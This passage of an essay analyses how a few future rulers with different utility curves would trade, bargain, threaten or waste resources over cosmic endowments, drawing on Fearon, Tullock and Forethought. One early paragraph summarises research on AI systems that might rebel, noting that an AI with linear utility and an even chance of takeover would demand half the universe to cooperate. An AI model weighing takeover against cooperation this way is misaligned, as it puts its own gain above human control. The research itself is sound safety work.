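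Two rulers with linear utility who divide a fixed endowment *X* meet the condition, since if one gets *x*, that ruler scores *x*/*X* and the other scores 1 − *x*/*X*. Both are indifferent between an even split and a coin flip in which the winner gets 90% and the loser 10%. No gamble over divisions can be better for both rulers than another, because their expected shares always add up to 100%.

Two logarithmic rulers don't meet the condition. Each prefers an even split to the coin flip, and would even accept a sure 30% instead of flipping. They disagree about who should have more, but neither wants to gamble over it. A linear ruler and a logarithmic ruler can also agree not to gamble. For example, both prefer a division of 60% for the linear ruler and 40% for the logarithmic ruler to the coin flip.

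*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies the same contrast to AI systems that might rebel. A system that values resources linearly and believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would not cooperate in exchange for less than half the universe. A system whose utility levels off very quickly would give up the same gamble for a 51% chance of about $394. The paper proposes training AI systems to be like the second kind. Nobody chooses rulers' preferences this way, but the calculation works for any decision-maker, so a ruler who values resources linearly and has an even chance of winning everything would also refuse any offer below half.

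Curvature also matters when a ruler must give up something other than stars to get more of them. Suppose a linear ruler and a logarithmic ruler would each be barely willing to give up a century of life to raise their share of 10^10 stars from 50% to 60%. The linear ruler therefore values a century at a billion stars. If there were 10^20 stars instead, he would give up the century for an extra billionth of a percentage point, while the logarithmic ruler would still require the full ten points. A satiable ruler who already had enough stars would not give up any of his life for more.

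As total resources grow, a linear ruler will sacrifice more for each percentage point of them, while a logarithmic ruler will sacrifice the same amount as before. A satiable ruler eventually has enough and will sacrifice nothing for more, so he is the only one of the three who drops out of the rivalry.

### Three pairs of rulers

Two rulers whose utility is linear in resources conflict over every star in the endowment, and no division satisfies both. Growth gives each ruler far more resources, but it also increases the number of stars each could take from the other.

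A linear ruler paired with a satiable one is much easier to accommodate. If the satiable ruler's satiation point is a billion stars, he needs one part in 100 billion of an endowment of 10^20 stars. The linear ruler wants those stars too, but he should concede them rather than accept even a one-in-50-billion risk of losing everything else. Forethought's essay describes a similar case in which a group with fairly ordinary ethical views turns the Milky Way into its utopia and a group of total utilitarians takes every other accessible galaxy. Both groups get very nearly everything they want.

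The satiable ruler may still want more than a billion stars, because he cares how his neighbour treats people elsewhere or because he fears a neighbour with 100 billion times his resources. Drexler asserts in his essay that stable defence is possible between parties with very unequal resources, but defers the full case. If Drexler is wrong, the satiable ruler could end up competing for stars he has no other use for.

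Two satiable rulers have no conflict over the endowment if it covers both satiation points. With points of 10^9 and 10^12 stars, the first could hold anything from a billion stars to nearly all 10^20 without leaving either short. If both points were 6 × 10^19, the endowment would fall 2 × 10^19 stars short, and the two would be rivals over every division in which both held between 40% and 60%. Satiable rulers would also be rivals early on, when they had only a few data centres or the first solar collectors to divide, unless each expected to have enough later and trusted the other to let him get it.

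Among five rulers, two with linear preferences are enough to sustain the rivalry. If the other three were satiable and took a billion stars each, essentially the whole endowment would remain for those two to compete over.

### Rulers who want to be first

Abundance is irrelevant to a ruler who cares only about having more than the others. Two such rulers can't both come first, so they would be rivals even if resources were infinite and neither had linear preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone who wants more galaxy-scale art installations than his cosmic rival has.

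Drexler answered in the 2018 talk that everyone could get richer while keeping their place. Billionaires would stay on top and build starships, while the world's poorest would have only orbital spacecraft. That might suit people who are already first, or who care about their rank but are willing to keep it. It would not satisfy a ruler in second place who wants to be first. Drexler concedes in his essay that the desire for status can limit how far growth brings people's goals together, and he treats the desire for power over others as a harder problem.

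In one respect, a ruler who wants rank is more dangerous than a linear one. A linear ruler has no reason to destroy his rival's stars unless doing so helps him capture or keep some. A ruler who wants to be first would accept a war that destroyed most of what both rulers held, as long as it left him ahead. But he may be easier to satisfy once he is ahead, because he gains nothing from a larger lead.

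### Why opposed interests need not mean fighting

If the three premises hold, two linear rulers have opposed interests over every division of the endowment, and growth alone won't change that. It doesn't follow that they would fight. War adds outcomes that both dislike. If they fight to a draw and destroy a fifth of the stars, each ends up with 40% of the original endowment, and both would have preferred a peaceful even split. Once war is an option, their situation is no longer adversarial in Khan and colleagues' sense.

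Economists who study conflict over resources have often held that more valuable resources make it worse. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2018) show in *The role of markets and preferences on resource conflicts* that this result depends on market conditions and people's preferences. The three premises don't cover the rulers' weapons, the cost of using them, or how far each ruler trusts the other to keep an agreement. A linear ruler would have to weigh all of these before attacking.

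## Trades that remain between resource-hungry rulers

A linear ruler can check whether his rival would rather trade before he plans an attack. The two have opposed interests over how many stars each gets, but they may also care where their stars are, how soon they can use them, what the stars contain, or how certain they are of getting them. If their preferences differ on any of these points, a trade can leave both better off.

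### A ruler who wants one galaxy

Trade can lead to a division in which one ruler keeps the Milky Way and the other gets everything else. Suppose a linear ruler and a satiable ruler each start with half of every galaxy, out of a total of 10^20 stars. The satiable ruler wants only to turn the Milky Way into a society he considers ideal, so he trades his half of every other galaxy for the linear ruler's half of the Milky Way. His score rises from 0.5 to 1. The linear ruler's score rises from 0.5 to almost 1, because the Milky Way's 250 billion stars are only about 2.5 billionths of the total.

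An uneven initial division changes little, because the satiable ruler can still trade for the rest of the Milky Way as long as he holds more than about 2.5 billionths of all resources.

The deal fails if both rulers want the same galaxy, which could easily happen, since all of them will have grown up in the Milky Way. The satiable ruler also has to trust a far larger neighbour to keep the bargain. MacAskill raised a bigger problem in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. When both sides value resources linearly, it is much harder to see where large gains would come from.

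### Place, time and material

Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought list several differences that could still lead groups with very advanced technology to trade. Some might value the Solar System more than distant galaxies, some might want stars with rocky planets to live on, and some might be impatient.

The impatient ruler described earlier, who values each year 2% less than the one before, can easily trade with a patient linear ruler. Even if his ships travel at nearly the speed of light, stars within 500 light years of the Sun supply about 99.7% of the value he places on all of space. There are only about 2 million of these stars, so a patient ruler with an endowment of 10^20 stars can give him all of them and lose about 2 parts in 10^14 of it.

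Two patient linear rulers can gain from trade if they need different resources. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines one faction that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and another that wants to run as many happy simulated minds as possible. The first needs planets for their iron and carbon, and the second needs stars for their energy, so they swap. Suppose one ruler gets 80% of his value from planets and 20% from starlight, and the other the reverse. If they split both resources evenly, each gets 50% of the value he would get from owning everything. If one takes all the planets and the other all the starlight, each gets 80%.

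It is unclear how long such differences would last. A ruler who could turn any matter into energy, for instance by dropping it into black holes, would care less whether he got planets or stars.

Rulers can also gain from trade if each wants his project in many places but cares less about each extra bit of it in the same place. Suppose a ruler's score from a galaxy is the square root of the fraction of it that serves his project. He still values galaxies linearly, so twice as many used in the same way are worth twice as much to him. If two such rulers each use half the galaxies only for their own projects, each averages 0.5 per galaxy across all the galaxies. If they split every galaxy evenly instead, each averages 0.71. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explores a related two-party model and finds larger gains with logarithmic returns than with square-root returns,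 because logarithmic returns diminish faster.

### Bets on how much there is

Rulers can bet on how many of the reachable galaxies other civilisations have already settled, because nobody knows. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that even a very advanced society might be unable to find out.

Suppose reachable space is equally likely to be empty, with an endowment of 10^20 stars, or crowded, with 10^18. A linear ruler and one other ruler each start with half of the endowment in either case. Two linear rulers who agree on these odds cannot find a bet that both want, because each cares only about the expected number of stars. But a linear ruler can gain a lot by betting with a logarithmic ruler, or with a ruler who cares about the size of his share rather than the number of stars in it.

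| The linear ruler's partner | Partner gets if space is crowded | Partner gets if space is empty | Linear ruler's gain in expected stars | Partner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | all 10^18 stars | 4 × 10^19 stars (40%) | 19% | 26%, measured by the sure holding he would accept instead |
| Cares about his share | all 10^18 stars | 2.5 × 10^19 stars (25%) | 49% | 25%, measured by his expected share |

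The linear ruler loses little by giving up the crowded case, since half of 10^18 stars is only 1% of what he would hold if space were empty. His partner cares a great deal about that case.

Two linear rulers could also bet if they disagreed about the odds, but the gains would be small. Suppose one thinks the chance that space is empty is 60% and the other thinks it is 40%. The first could give up its stars in the crowded case for an equal number of the second's stars in the empty case. Each would expect to gain less than half a percent, because they would have few stars to stake in a crowded universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think superintelligent advice might make such disagreements less common.

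Two risk-seeking rulers can both gain from a pure gamble, since each would rather flip a coin for the whole endowment than keep half of it. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

Forethought, in *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), expects trade over risk to have a large effect on who owns which resources. People whose preferences level off would keep safe resources near Earth, and people with linear preferences would take distant ones that might already be occupied. Most of the endowment would then pass by consent to those with linear preferences.

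### One use that serves two rulers

A *hybrid good* is a single use of resources that satisfies two different sets of values. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, built jointly by people who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom. Suppose such a society is 90% as good as pure bliss to one ruler and 90% as good as pure wisdom to the other. If each rules half the stars and builds only what he likes best, each gets 50% of the value he would get from using all the stars that way, compared with 90% if both build the hybrid everywhere.

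Tomasik gives a more mundane example, in which one faction wants paperclips and another wants staples. They have nothing to trade unless the two products can be combined. If someone designs a staple with room for a paperclip inside, the staple faction can make both.

MacAskill says that for a hybrid to benefit two kinds of utilitarian who disagree about which lives are best, it must be more than 50% as good as the ideal on both views. That is correct if the two rulers hold equal amounts and devote everything to the hybrid. If they devote only part of their resources to it, the hybrid can score below 50% on one view. Suppose it is 90% as good as the ideal for the first ruler but only 20% as good for the second. They could use 60% of the stars for the hybrid and let the second ruler use the other 40% as he likes. The first then scores 0.54 and the second 0.52, so both beat the 0.5 they would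 get alone. In general, such a deal exists whenever the hybrid's scores on the different views add up to more than 1.

That condition is easier to meet in a larger group. Ten equal rulers each score 0.1 alone, so using all the stars in a way that is 15% as good as each ruler's ideal would raise every score to 0.15. Two equal rulers each score 0.5 alone, so a shared use would have to be more than 50% as good as each ruler's ideal, and it could at most double their scores.

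MacAskill speculates that good enough hybrids usually won't exist between linear views, because he expects the very best uses of resources to be far better than slightly different ones. This fits his and Moorhouse's point that compromises do badly when each side's ideal use of a star is very particular. Even two people who agree that only happiness matters would have to agree on which experiences, including ones nobody has had yet, are best, and on what sizes and types of brain produce them with the fewest resources.

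I think this is a good argument about rulers who want to maximise something narrow. It is weaker for rulers who want something loosely defined, such as a flourishing civilisation, since many designs might come close to that. Nobody knows which sort of aim people would have after long reflection, or which aims very advanced technology could combine.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people who nearly agree may have the least to trade. In their example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob can't use one temple to honour both gods, but Annie and Claudia could perhaps put temples in a protected wilderness. By the same logic, two rulers from the same movement who split over doctrine might have less to trade than two who never had anything in common.

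Rulers have less to fear from losing if they place some value on each other's projects. Suppose each thinks the other's favourite project is a tenth as good as his own. If having every star scores 1, he scores 0.1 when he loses everything and 0.55 with an even split. The two still have nothing to swap, because each would use every star he holds for his own project.

A ruler can also give a rival resources to stop doing something harmful. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill, described a faction that causes suffering only because it makes its project slightly more efficient. Another faction, which hates suffering, could give it stars in exchange for using a different design. If the change reduces the first faction's output by 1%, gaining 2% more stars leaves it better off. MacAskill expects such cases to be uncommon at the largest scale. A ruler may think a rival who fills galaxies with the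 wrong kind of happiness has wasted them, but the rival hasn't hurt anyone.

### Why pooling needs a crowd

Forethought's 2026 article describes a much larger source of gains, *moral public goods*, which exists even when everyone's preferences are linear. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Reducing poverty in distant countries is an example.

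In the article's main case, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can use it privately, for instance to run simulations of himself, or for something that everyone values, such as new civilisations of happy people. Each values private use of a galaxy 1,000 times as much as spending it on the common good, and hardly values other people's private uses at all. Without an agreement, everyone chooses private use. If they all agree to spend everything on the common good, each benefits from a million galaxies of it. That is worth as much to him as 1,000 galaxies for private use, so he ends up 1,000 times better off.

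Suppose *N* participants each hold *r* stars, and each values a star in private use *k* times as much as a star given to the common good. A participant who uses all their stars privately scores *r*. If everyone pools their stars, the common good receives *N* × *r* stars and each participant scores *N* × *r*/*k*. Pooling therefore multiplies each participant's score by *N*/*k*.

With *k* at 1,000, a million people gain a factor of 1,000 and a thousand people break even. With ten rulers, each one's score would fall to 10/1,000, or one hundredth, of what it was. They would be right to refuse, and no amount of extra wealth would change that, because *r* cancels out of the comparison.

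Forethought also gives an example that includes ordinary consumption. The world has $100 trillion and 10 billion people. Each person gets steeply diminishing value from basic goods, 0.025 units from each dollar they spend on private projects, and only 5 × 10^-12 units from each dollar anyone spends on the common good. The last row of the table applies the same values to ten rulers.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Private projects | Common good |
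|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | almost everything | $0 |
| 10 billion people, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |
| Ten rulers, with coordination | $4,000 | almost everything | $0 |

When 10 billion people agree to give equally to the common good, each dollar that one of them gives comes with a dollar from everyone else, for a total of 10 billion dollars. That total is worth 0.05 to him, twice as much as a dollar spent on his private projects. When only ten rulers make the same agreement, it is worth 5 × 10^-11 to each of them per dollar given, and a dollar spent on private projects is worth 500 million times as much.

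The result depends on *k*, which nobody has measured for decisions like these. Forethought thinks values of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. With ten rulers, *k* would have to be below ten for the trade to work. A reader of Paul Christiano's online post *Moral public goods* argued that people who really wanted a world without poverty would make more effort to coordinate than they do, so charity is probably more about being seen as good, even if only by oneself. If that is right, *k* could be enormous for rulers, who have little need to impress anyone.

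A few rulers could still pool their resources if they had something important in common. Forethought points out that a nationalist who values his nation's benefit 100 times as much as everyone's would rather pool with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. Similarly, if three rulers shared a religion and each valued resources spent on spreading it half as much as resources for private use, pooling would give each of them 1.5 times as much value.

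Rulers may not need to pool resources if their private wants level off and they care even slightly about the common good, because most of their stars would then go to it anyway. In one of Forethought's variants, a single dictator of this kind spends more on the common good than a large coordinated population does, because each person in the population has to satisfy their own wants first. In another variant, people give a fixed percentage of their resources to shared causes regardless of how much good it does, so pooling doesn't change how much they give.

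Large groups have trouble with free riders. In the example with a million people, someone who breaks the agreement gains a galaxy for himself and reduces the common good by one galaxy, a loss he values at a thousandth of a galaxy of his own. Forethought models a contract that takes effect only if at least 90% of people sign. With 1,000 people who value the common good at 1% of private use, it takes effect about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it at 0.001%, the chance is 0.001%, even though success would give each person $900 of benefit for a $1 contribution.

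A handful of rulers could coordinate more easily than a large group. They could use a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign, so each would know that refusing would block it. Forethought calls such contracts brittle in large groups, where somebody always refuses, but five or ten people can negotiate until everyone has signed. However, rulers usually have no deal worth signing.

Forethought suggests one way around the small number of rulers. If the universe is large enough, it may contain a vast number of decision-makers who reason much like a given ruler but are beyond any contact with him. When he gives stars to a common good, he gets some evidence that they have made the same choice. On *evidential decision theory*, the view that people should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, he should count their gifts as well as his own. Even a dictator would then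 have a strong reason to contribute. The argument works only if he accepts this theory and believes that the others resemble him closely enough and share the common value. The article's writers disagree about how much the correlation would multiply his gift. A ruler who distrusts his four neighbours seems unlikely to give up stars because of this argument.

### Threats

A ruler who cares about what happens in other rulers' territory has more to trade, but is also open to extortion. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he agrees, he loses resources to projects he thinks are worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, he would have been better off without her. Giving rivals resources to stop harmful practices creates the same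 problem, since someone can start a practice in order to be compensated for stopping. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that extortion is his biggest worry about relying on trade.

Even rare threats can cancel large gains if a ruler weighs bad things more heavily than good ones. Suppose he thinks using one star to create misery is as bad as putting *w* stars to their best use is good. If a fraction *f* of the endowment goes to carrying out threats against his values and the rest goes to uses he thinks ideal, the total is worth (1 − *f*) − *w* × *f* to him. This falls to zero when half the endowment goes to threats if *w* is 1, but a tenth of a percent is enough if *w* is 1,000.

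A ruler who makes a threat usually doesn't want to carry it out, because doing so would use up stars he could keep for himself. The threat works only if others believe he would carry it out anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help honest traders who don't trust one another, but the same ability to bind oneself would also make threats more believable.

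Some values leave a ruler open to manipulation even when nobody threatens him. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) describes a case in which everyone in the Milky Way wants to raise the average wellbeing of all lives, while everyone in the Andromeda Galaxy wants to raise the total. The Andromedans could create a huge number of lives with wellbeing close to zero, which might take few resources. This would lower the average so much that almost any happy life would raise it, so the people of the Milky Way would start creating as many happy lives as they could, as the Andromedans want. The people of the Milky Way couldn't manipulate the Andromedans in the same way, because how the Andromedans value their own choices doesn't depend on what exists elsewhere.

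A few rulers with opposed values may be especially exposed to threats. Each controls enough resources to carry out a very large threat and can study the others closely enough to learn what they would give up the most to prevent, and there is no government above them to forbid it. On the other hand, so few rulers can watch one another and retaliate, and the others have less reason to threaten a ruler who is known never to give in. A ruler who cares only about his own stars cannot be swayed by threats to harm animals or strangers, though he can still be swayed by threats of attack.

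Very little public research addresses which of these effects would be stronger. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats closely, and that researchers are reluctant to publish because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. They expect that people with good values would be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to those who make them, even if nobody ever carried one out. They also doubt that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented extortion, or that such a system would last. A ruler who expected to profit from threats would have a reason to oppose it.

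## When opposed interests lead to costly struggle

Two rulers with linear preferences who have run out of useful trades can still agree on a division, or one can try to take more by force. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight, since war is costly and some peaceful deal should be better for both sides.

### How much a war would have to destroy

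In Fearon's example, two people can share $100 if they agree on a split. Either can instead start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. These splits make up the *bargaining range*.

Suppose both rulers value resources linearly, and a war would destroy a fraction *d* of the endowment and leave the rest to ruler A with probability *p*, or otherwise to ruler B. A expects a share of *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which add up to 1 − *d*. A peaceful division preserves the whole endowment, so the bargaining range, the set of divisions both prefer to war, has width *d* whatever the value of *p*. For example, if war would destroy 20% of the stars and A would win 60% of the time, A expects 48% from fighting and B expects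 32%, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 48% and 68%.

Linear rulers might have little room for a peaceful bargain, because a war might destroy very little compared with an astronomical prize. A war that wrecked the entire Milky Way would destroy only 2.5 billionths of an endowment of 10^20 stars, and the bargaining range would be just as narrow. The range narrows further as the prize grows. If Fearon's two people were bargaining over $1 trillion and war still cost each of them $20, the range would shrink from 40% of the prize to one part in 25 billion.

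Even the narrow range contains 250 billion stars, but a slight disagreement about who would win can eliminate it. If two linear rulers each put their own chance of winning at 50.1%, no division satisfies both unless war would destroy about 0.2% of all the resources. If each is 90% sure of winning, war would have to destroy more than 44%.

Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would assign the same odds to each outcome of a war. On his account, leaders disagree because each knows things the other doesn't, and each may have reason to hide or exaggerate those things to get a better deal. Rulers with equally capable AI advisers might disagree less, at least about whatever both can observe. But a ruler whose best weapon depends on surprise can't reveal it to prove his strength without losing that advantage.

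Fearon's other main cause of war is that one side may later have a reason to break the deal, for instance after a shift in power. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later article, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but don't guarantee it. It compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin landed heads. Two rulers with a very narrow bargaining range could stay at peace for a long time and still end up fighting.

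The prize might be hard to divide, for example if each ruler insists on having the only army in space. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, and points out that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Powell (2006) finds that even when the prize is indivisible, there are agreements both sides would prefer to war. Two rulers with linear utility could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as a war would, and avoid the war's destruction.

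The bargaining range is wide when a war could ruin everyone. Suppose a war would have a 10% chance of destroying both rulers' machines and leaving nobody able to reach the galaxies. To a ruler who values resources linearly, that risk is as bad as losing 10% of the endowment, so the range is 10% wide, or 10^19 stars. Shelters that guaranteed a surviving winner would narrow it.

A defender can also deliberately make war less worthwhile for an attacker. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could burn its resources rather than let an invader take them. If a ruler with half the stars attacked such a rival, he could win completely and still have only half, minus what he used up in the war. The threat is fairly believable, because a defeated ruler loses his stars anyway. It wouldn't stop an attacker who could seize the rival's machines before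 they burned the resources. Sandberg adds that it might not stop an invader with goals other than resources, which would include a ruler who only wants to come first.

### Which rulers would gamble

Fearon assumes that leaders are either neutral toward risk, as linear rulers are, or averse to it. Risk aversion widens the bargaining range. Each ruler in the table can either keep what he holds or fight for all 10^20 stars, and he keeps one star if he loses. The table gives the chance of winning above which he would fight.

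| Ruler | Holds half the stars | Holds 1% | Holds a billionth (10^11 stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 1% | one in a billion |
| Logarithmic | 98.5% | 90% | 55% |
| Satiable, with a satiation point of 10^9 | never | never | never |
| Risk-seeking (utility is the square of the stars he holds) | 25% | 0.01% | practically any chance |

A linear ruler should attack when his chance of conquering everything exceeds his current share. If he holds 1%, a 2% chance is enough. Peace between linear rulers therefore depends on how closely their shares match their chances of winning. A logarithmic ruler with 1% would stay at peace even with an 89% chance of conquering everything.

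Rulers with logarithmic utility can also prefer peace when they overestimate their odds of winning. If two of them are each 90% sure of winning, both still prefer any division that gives each more than 1% to war, even if war would destroy nothing.

As with the earlier coin flips, a logarithmic ruler is less cautious when he has less to lose. If the loser kept a tenth of what he held before, the logarithmic ruler's threshold would fall from 98.5% to 77% when he holds half the stars, and from 90% to 33% when he holds 1%. The linear ruler's thresholds would fall only slightly, to 47% and 0.9%. So logarithmic rulers are more tempted by mild wars than by total ones, and a promise to treat the loser generously could make an attack more likely.

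The satiable ruler in the table never fights because he already has more than he can use. If he held only 10^8 stars, a tenth of what he needs, he would fight at any chance of winning above 10%, but someone could dissuade him by giving him relatively few stars.

Fearon makes an exception for risk-seeking rulers. He compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, though he suggests Hitler may have been one. Two evenly matched rulers of the kind in the table would have no fixed division that both preferred to war unless the war destroyed more than 29% of the stars. They could still toss a coin for everything instead of fighting.

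### Spending to improve the odds

So far the odds of winning have been fixed, but rulers can improve them by building more weapons. In a *contest*, each side spends resources to raise its chance of winning a prize, and loses what it spends whether or not it wins. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model in 1980. It works like a lottery in which each unit of spending buys one ticket, so a side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

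Suppose two linear rulers compete for a prize worth *v* to each. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), so his expected gain is *va*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*. He keeps increasing his spending until the expected value added by one more unit, *vb*/(*a* + *b*)², falls to 1. B does the same. Because they face the same problem, *a* equals *b*, and each spends *v*/4. Together they spend half the value of the prize, yet each has the same 50% chance of winning as if neither had spent anything.

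With *n* equal rulers, each spends (*n* − 1)/*n*² of the prize on the struggle, and together they use up (*n* − 1)/*n* of it. Five rulers use up 80%, leaving each with a net gain of 4% of the prize on average, compared with 20% from an equal split.

The waste falls sharply if one ruler cares much less than the other. Suppose the prize is worth *v* to A and *w* to B. By the same reasoning, each spends in proportion to what the prize is worth to him, and together they spend *vw*/(*v* + *w*). If B values the prize a hundredth as much as A, the total is *v*/101, just under 1% of what the prize is worth to A, and B wins one time in 101. A satiable ruler who could use only 1% of the contested stars would be roughly in B's position. A rival with linear preferences would expect to gain about 98% of the prize's value from the contest, after subtracting what he spends, so he would do better to hand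 over the 1% and keep 99%.

Contested resources tend to go to the ruler who cares most about getting more of them, even if he starts out no stronger than his rival.

*Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) describes a more general version of Tullock's lottery, in which a sensitivity parameter *r* sets how strongly a player's performance affects his chance of winning. The lottery is the case where *r* is 1. Two equal rulers together waste a fraction *r*/2 of the prize when *r* is at most 2. If luck decides most of the outcome and *r* is 0.2, they waste 10%. If *r* is 2, they waste all of it. Machines that fight and plan with few mistakes might make a small advantage more decisive, which would raise *r*, but nobody has seen such a war.

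The model also assumes that the players can spend as much as they want. Two rulers who hold only the Solar System can't use up half of a prize of 10^20 stars. Each would spend everything he had, because he has far less than a quarter of the prize. The waste would be about one part in 10^20 of the prize. Anyone living in the Solar System could lose everything, but a linear ruler would hardly count that as a loss unless he cared about the people there.

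### How people behave in contests

Laboratory experiments suggest that people spend even more than the model predicts. Millner and Pratt ran the first test in 1989. Their subjects competed in pairs for $8 and on average spent significantly more than the predicted $2 each. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments with Tullock's lottery and found significant overspending in 28 of them. The median excess was 72%, and the 28 experiments ranged from 10% to 256%. In some of them, subjects lost money on average. With an excess of 72%, two players together spend 86% of the prize's value, where the model predicts half.

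Larger groups overspend by more. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, subjects spent 30% more than predicted in pairs, 61% more in groups of four and 230% more in groups of nine. The model already predicts that larger groups spend more in total, so these figures imply total spending of about 1.2 times the prize in groups of four and almost three times the prize in groups of nine.

People overspend partly because they make mistakes. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, groups of four competed for a prize of 120 tokens, and the model predicted that each person would spend 22.5. Subjects who could spend up to 60 tokens averaged 29.3, and those who could spend only up to 40 averaged 21.0. Someone choosing at random would average 30 and 20, respectively. The two experiments that found no significant overspending both had low spending limits. One allowed subjects to spend up to 24 on a prize of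 32, and the other up to 20 on a prize of 72.

Across the 30 experiments, Sheremeta found that overspending rose with the amount of money subjects started with, relative to the prize. Other economists reanalysed his data in a comment, also titled *Overbidding And Heterogeneous Behavior In Contest Experiments*. They found support for overspending levelling off as starting money increases, and also for it eventually falling. So the experiments are better evidence that low spending limits prevent overspending than that more wealth always increases it.

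Some people also like winning for its own sake. After 30 rounds with a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked subjects to bid for a prize of zero and told them they would have to pay whatever they bid. More than 40% bid something. Subjects who bid more for the zero prize tended to have bid more in the earlier rounds (correlation 0.31).

It is hard to say whether rulers would overspend more or less than these subjects, who were playing for small sums. Good AI advice should prevent many of the mistakes, but people who enjoy winning are probably more likely to end up ruling, and advice wouldn't stop them from enjoying it. The experiments also give little reason to think that rulers would learn to hold back by dealing with the same few rivals for a long time. Sheremeta expected subjects who met the same opponents repeatedly to spend less, but the difference he found was too small to distinguish from chance.

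The model does much better at predicting what makes spending rise or fall. In his 2018 review, Sheremeta reports that total spending rises with the size of the prize and generally with the number of players, and falls when luck matters more. It also falls when the players are unequal, because the weaker ones cut back. This supports the claim that two evenly matched linear rulers would waste more than an unequal pair.

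Real conflicts are harder to learn from than laboratory contests. Sheremeta notes that researchers outside the laboratory usually see only performance, which mixes effort with ability and luck, and that people choose which contests to enter. Researchers also can't rerun a war over an oil field with a smaller field to see whether the fighting changes. The theory is also less clear than the laboratory results suggest, because Dickson and colleagues found that markets and preferences matter too. For example, a rich mine might raise local wages and make it harder to recruit soldiers. Rulers with armies of machines would not face that restraint, so we might learn little about them from even a good historical study.

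### Racing for the galaxies

Rulers can also waste resources without attacking one another. If an unclaimed star belongs to whoever reaches it first, each ruler has a reason to spend more on getting there sooner.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models space colonization in which a "seed" lands at a star, builds a colony from the resources there, and the colony launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, and the colonies differ in what they value. Eventually, the colonies at the frontier in the model are the ones that did whatever was necessary to stay there.

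Suppose that each colony at the front founded two new ones on average. Some line of colonies could then give up part of that growth to travel faster and take the next stars first. Others would have to match it or fall behind. The race continues until no line has any growth left to give up, so on average only one of the seeds each colony launches survives to found another. Nearly everything the colonies at the front produce goes into reaching the next star, and they would give up a great deal for seeds more likely to survive the journey. If the risk per light year is constant, a thousand seeds that travel four times as far on average before being destroyed are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

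Hanson compares the colonization race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists in a hurry would use whatever supports fast growth and skip slower projects, such as capturing most of a star's light. He mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources and no aliens, and in his model a wave of colonists could have passed through our region and left the Solar System untouched. But colonists who fell behind would still have the preferences of racers, and would rush after the front rather than build something lasting. A ruler who launched the first seeds because he wanted galaxies full of happy people would get very little of what he wanted.

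Hanson says his analysis neglects important possibilities, including coordination among colonies and slower waves of colonists with different preferences. His model also depends on many generations of colonies. Sandberg argues that selection would have little time to work if probes flew directly from the Solar System to distant galaxies. In that case, racing need not use many resources. He calculates that if engineers could turn matter completely into energy, one solar system's worth of material would be enough to send thousands of tonnes of probes toward every reachable star at about 96% of the speed of light.

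The incentive to burn more fuel is still strong. Suppose a ruler makes a fraction *f* of his material into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. Sandberg shows that the probes leave at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. A ruler who burns 90% of his material reaches 99.5% of light speed. One who burns 99% reaches 99.995% but has only a tenth as many probes of the same size. Over a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of space, the faster fleet arrives about five million years earlier.

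Sandberg finds that if two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the richer one gets everything, because it can send the same probes to the same targets and use its extra resources to make them faster. The poorer group's best hope is to aim secretly for a few targets. But dust and radiation destroy probes that go too fast, and once both groups reach that limit, extra resources can't make their probes any faster. Each group then gains by sending more probes, since the other side's might fail or arrive later. This is close to Tullock's lottery, and Sandberg lists it as one of two situations in which spending any amount of resources on probes could be rational. The other is a route so dangerous that only a huge number of probes would get one through.

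One of his examples also weakens the argument that there would be few generations. Two groups race to a destination 200 light years away. The group with 80% of a solar system's resources travels at 83% of light speed and takes 240 years. The other travels at only 55% and would take 361 years. However, if the slower group first gathers material from nearby stars and then heads for the destination, it can get there in 214 years. Gathering for less than 7 years isn't enough to win, and gathering for more than 40 gives the rival too large a head start. Rulers would therefore have reason to stop for resources. Each stop adds a generation and gives them more to spend on the next stage. They could then burn far more than the Solar System, so their current wealth would no longer limit how much of the endowment they could use up in a contest.

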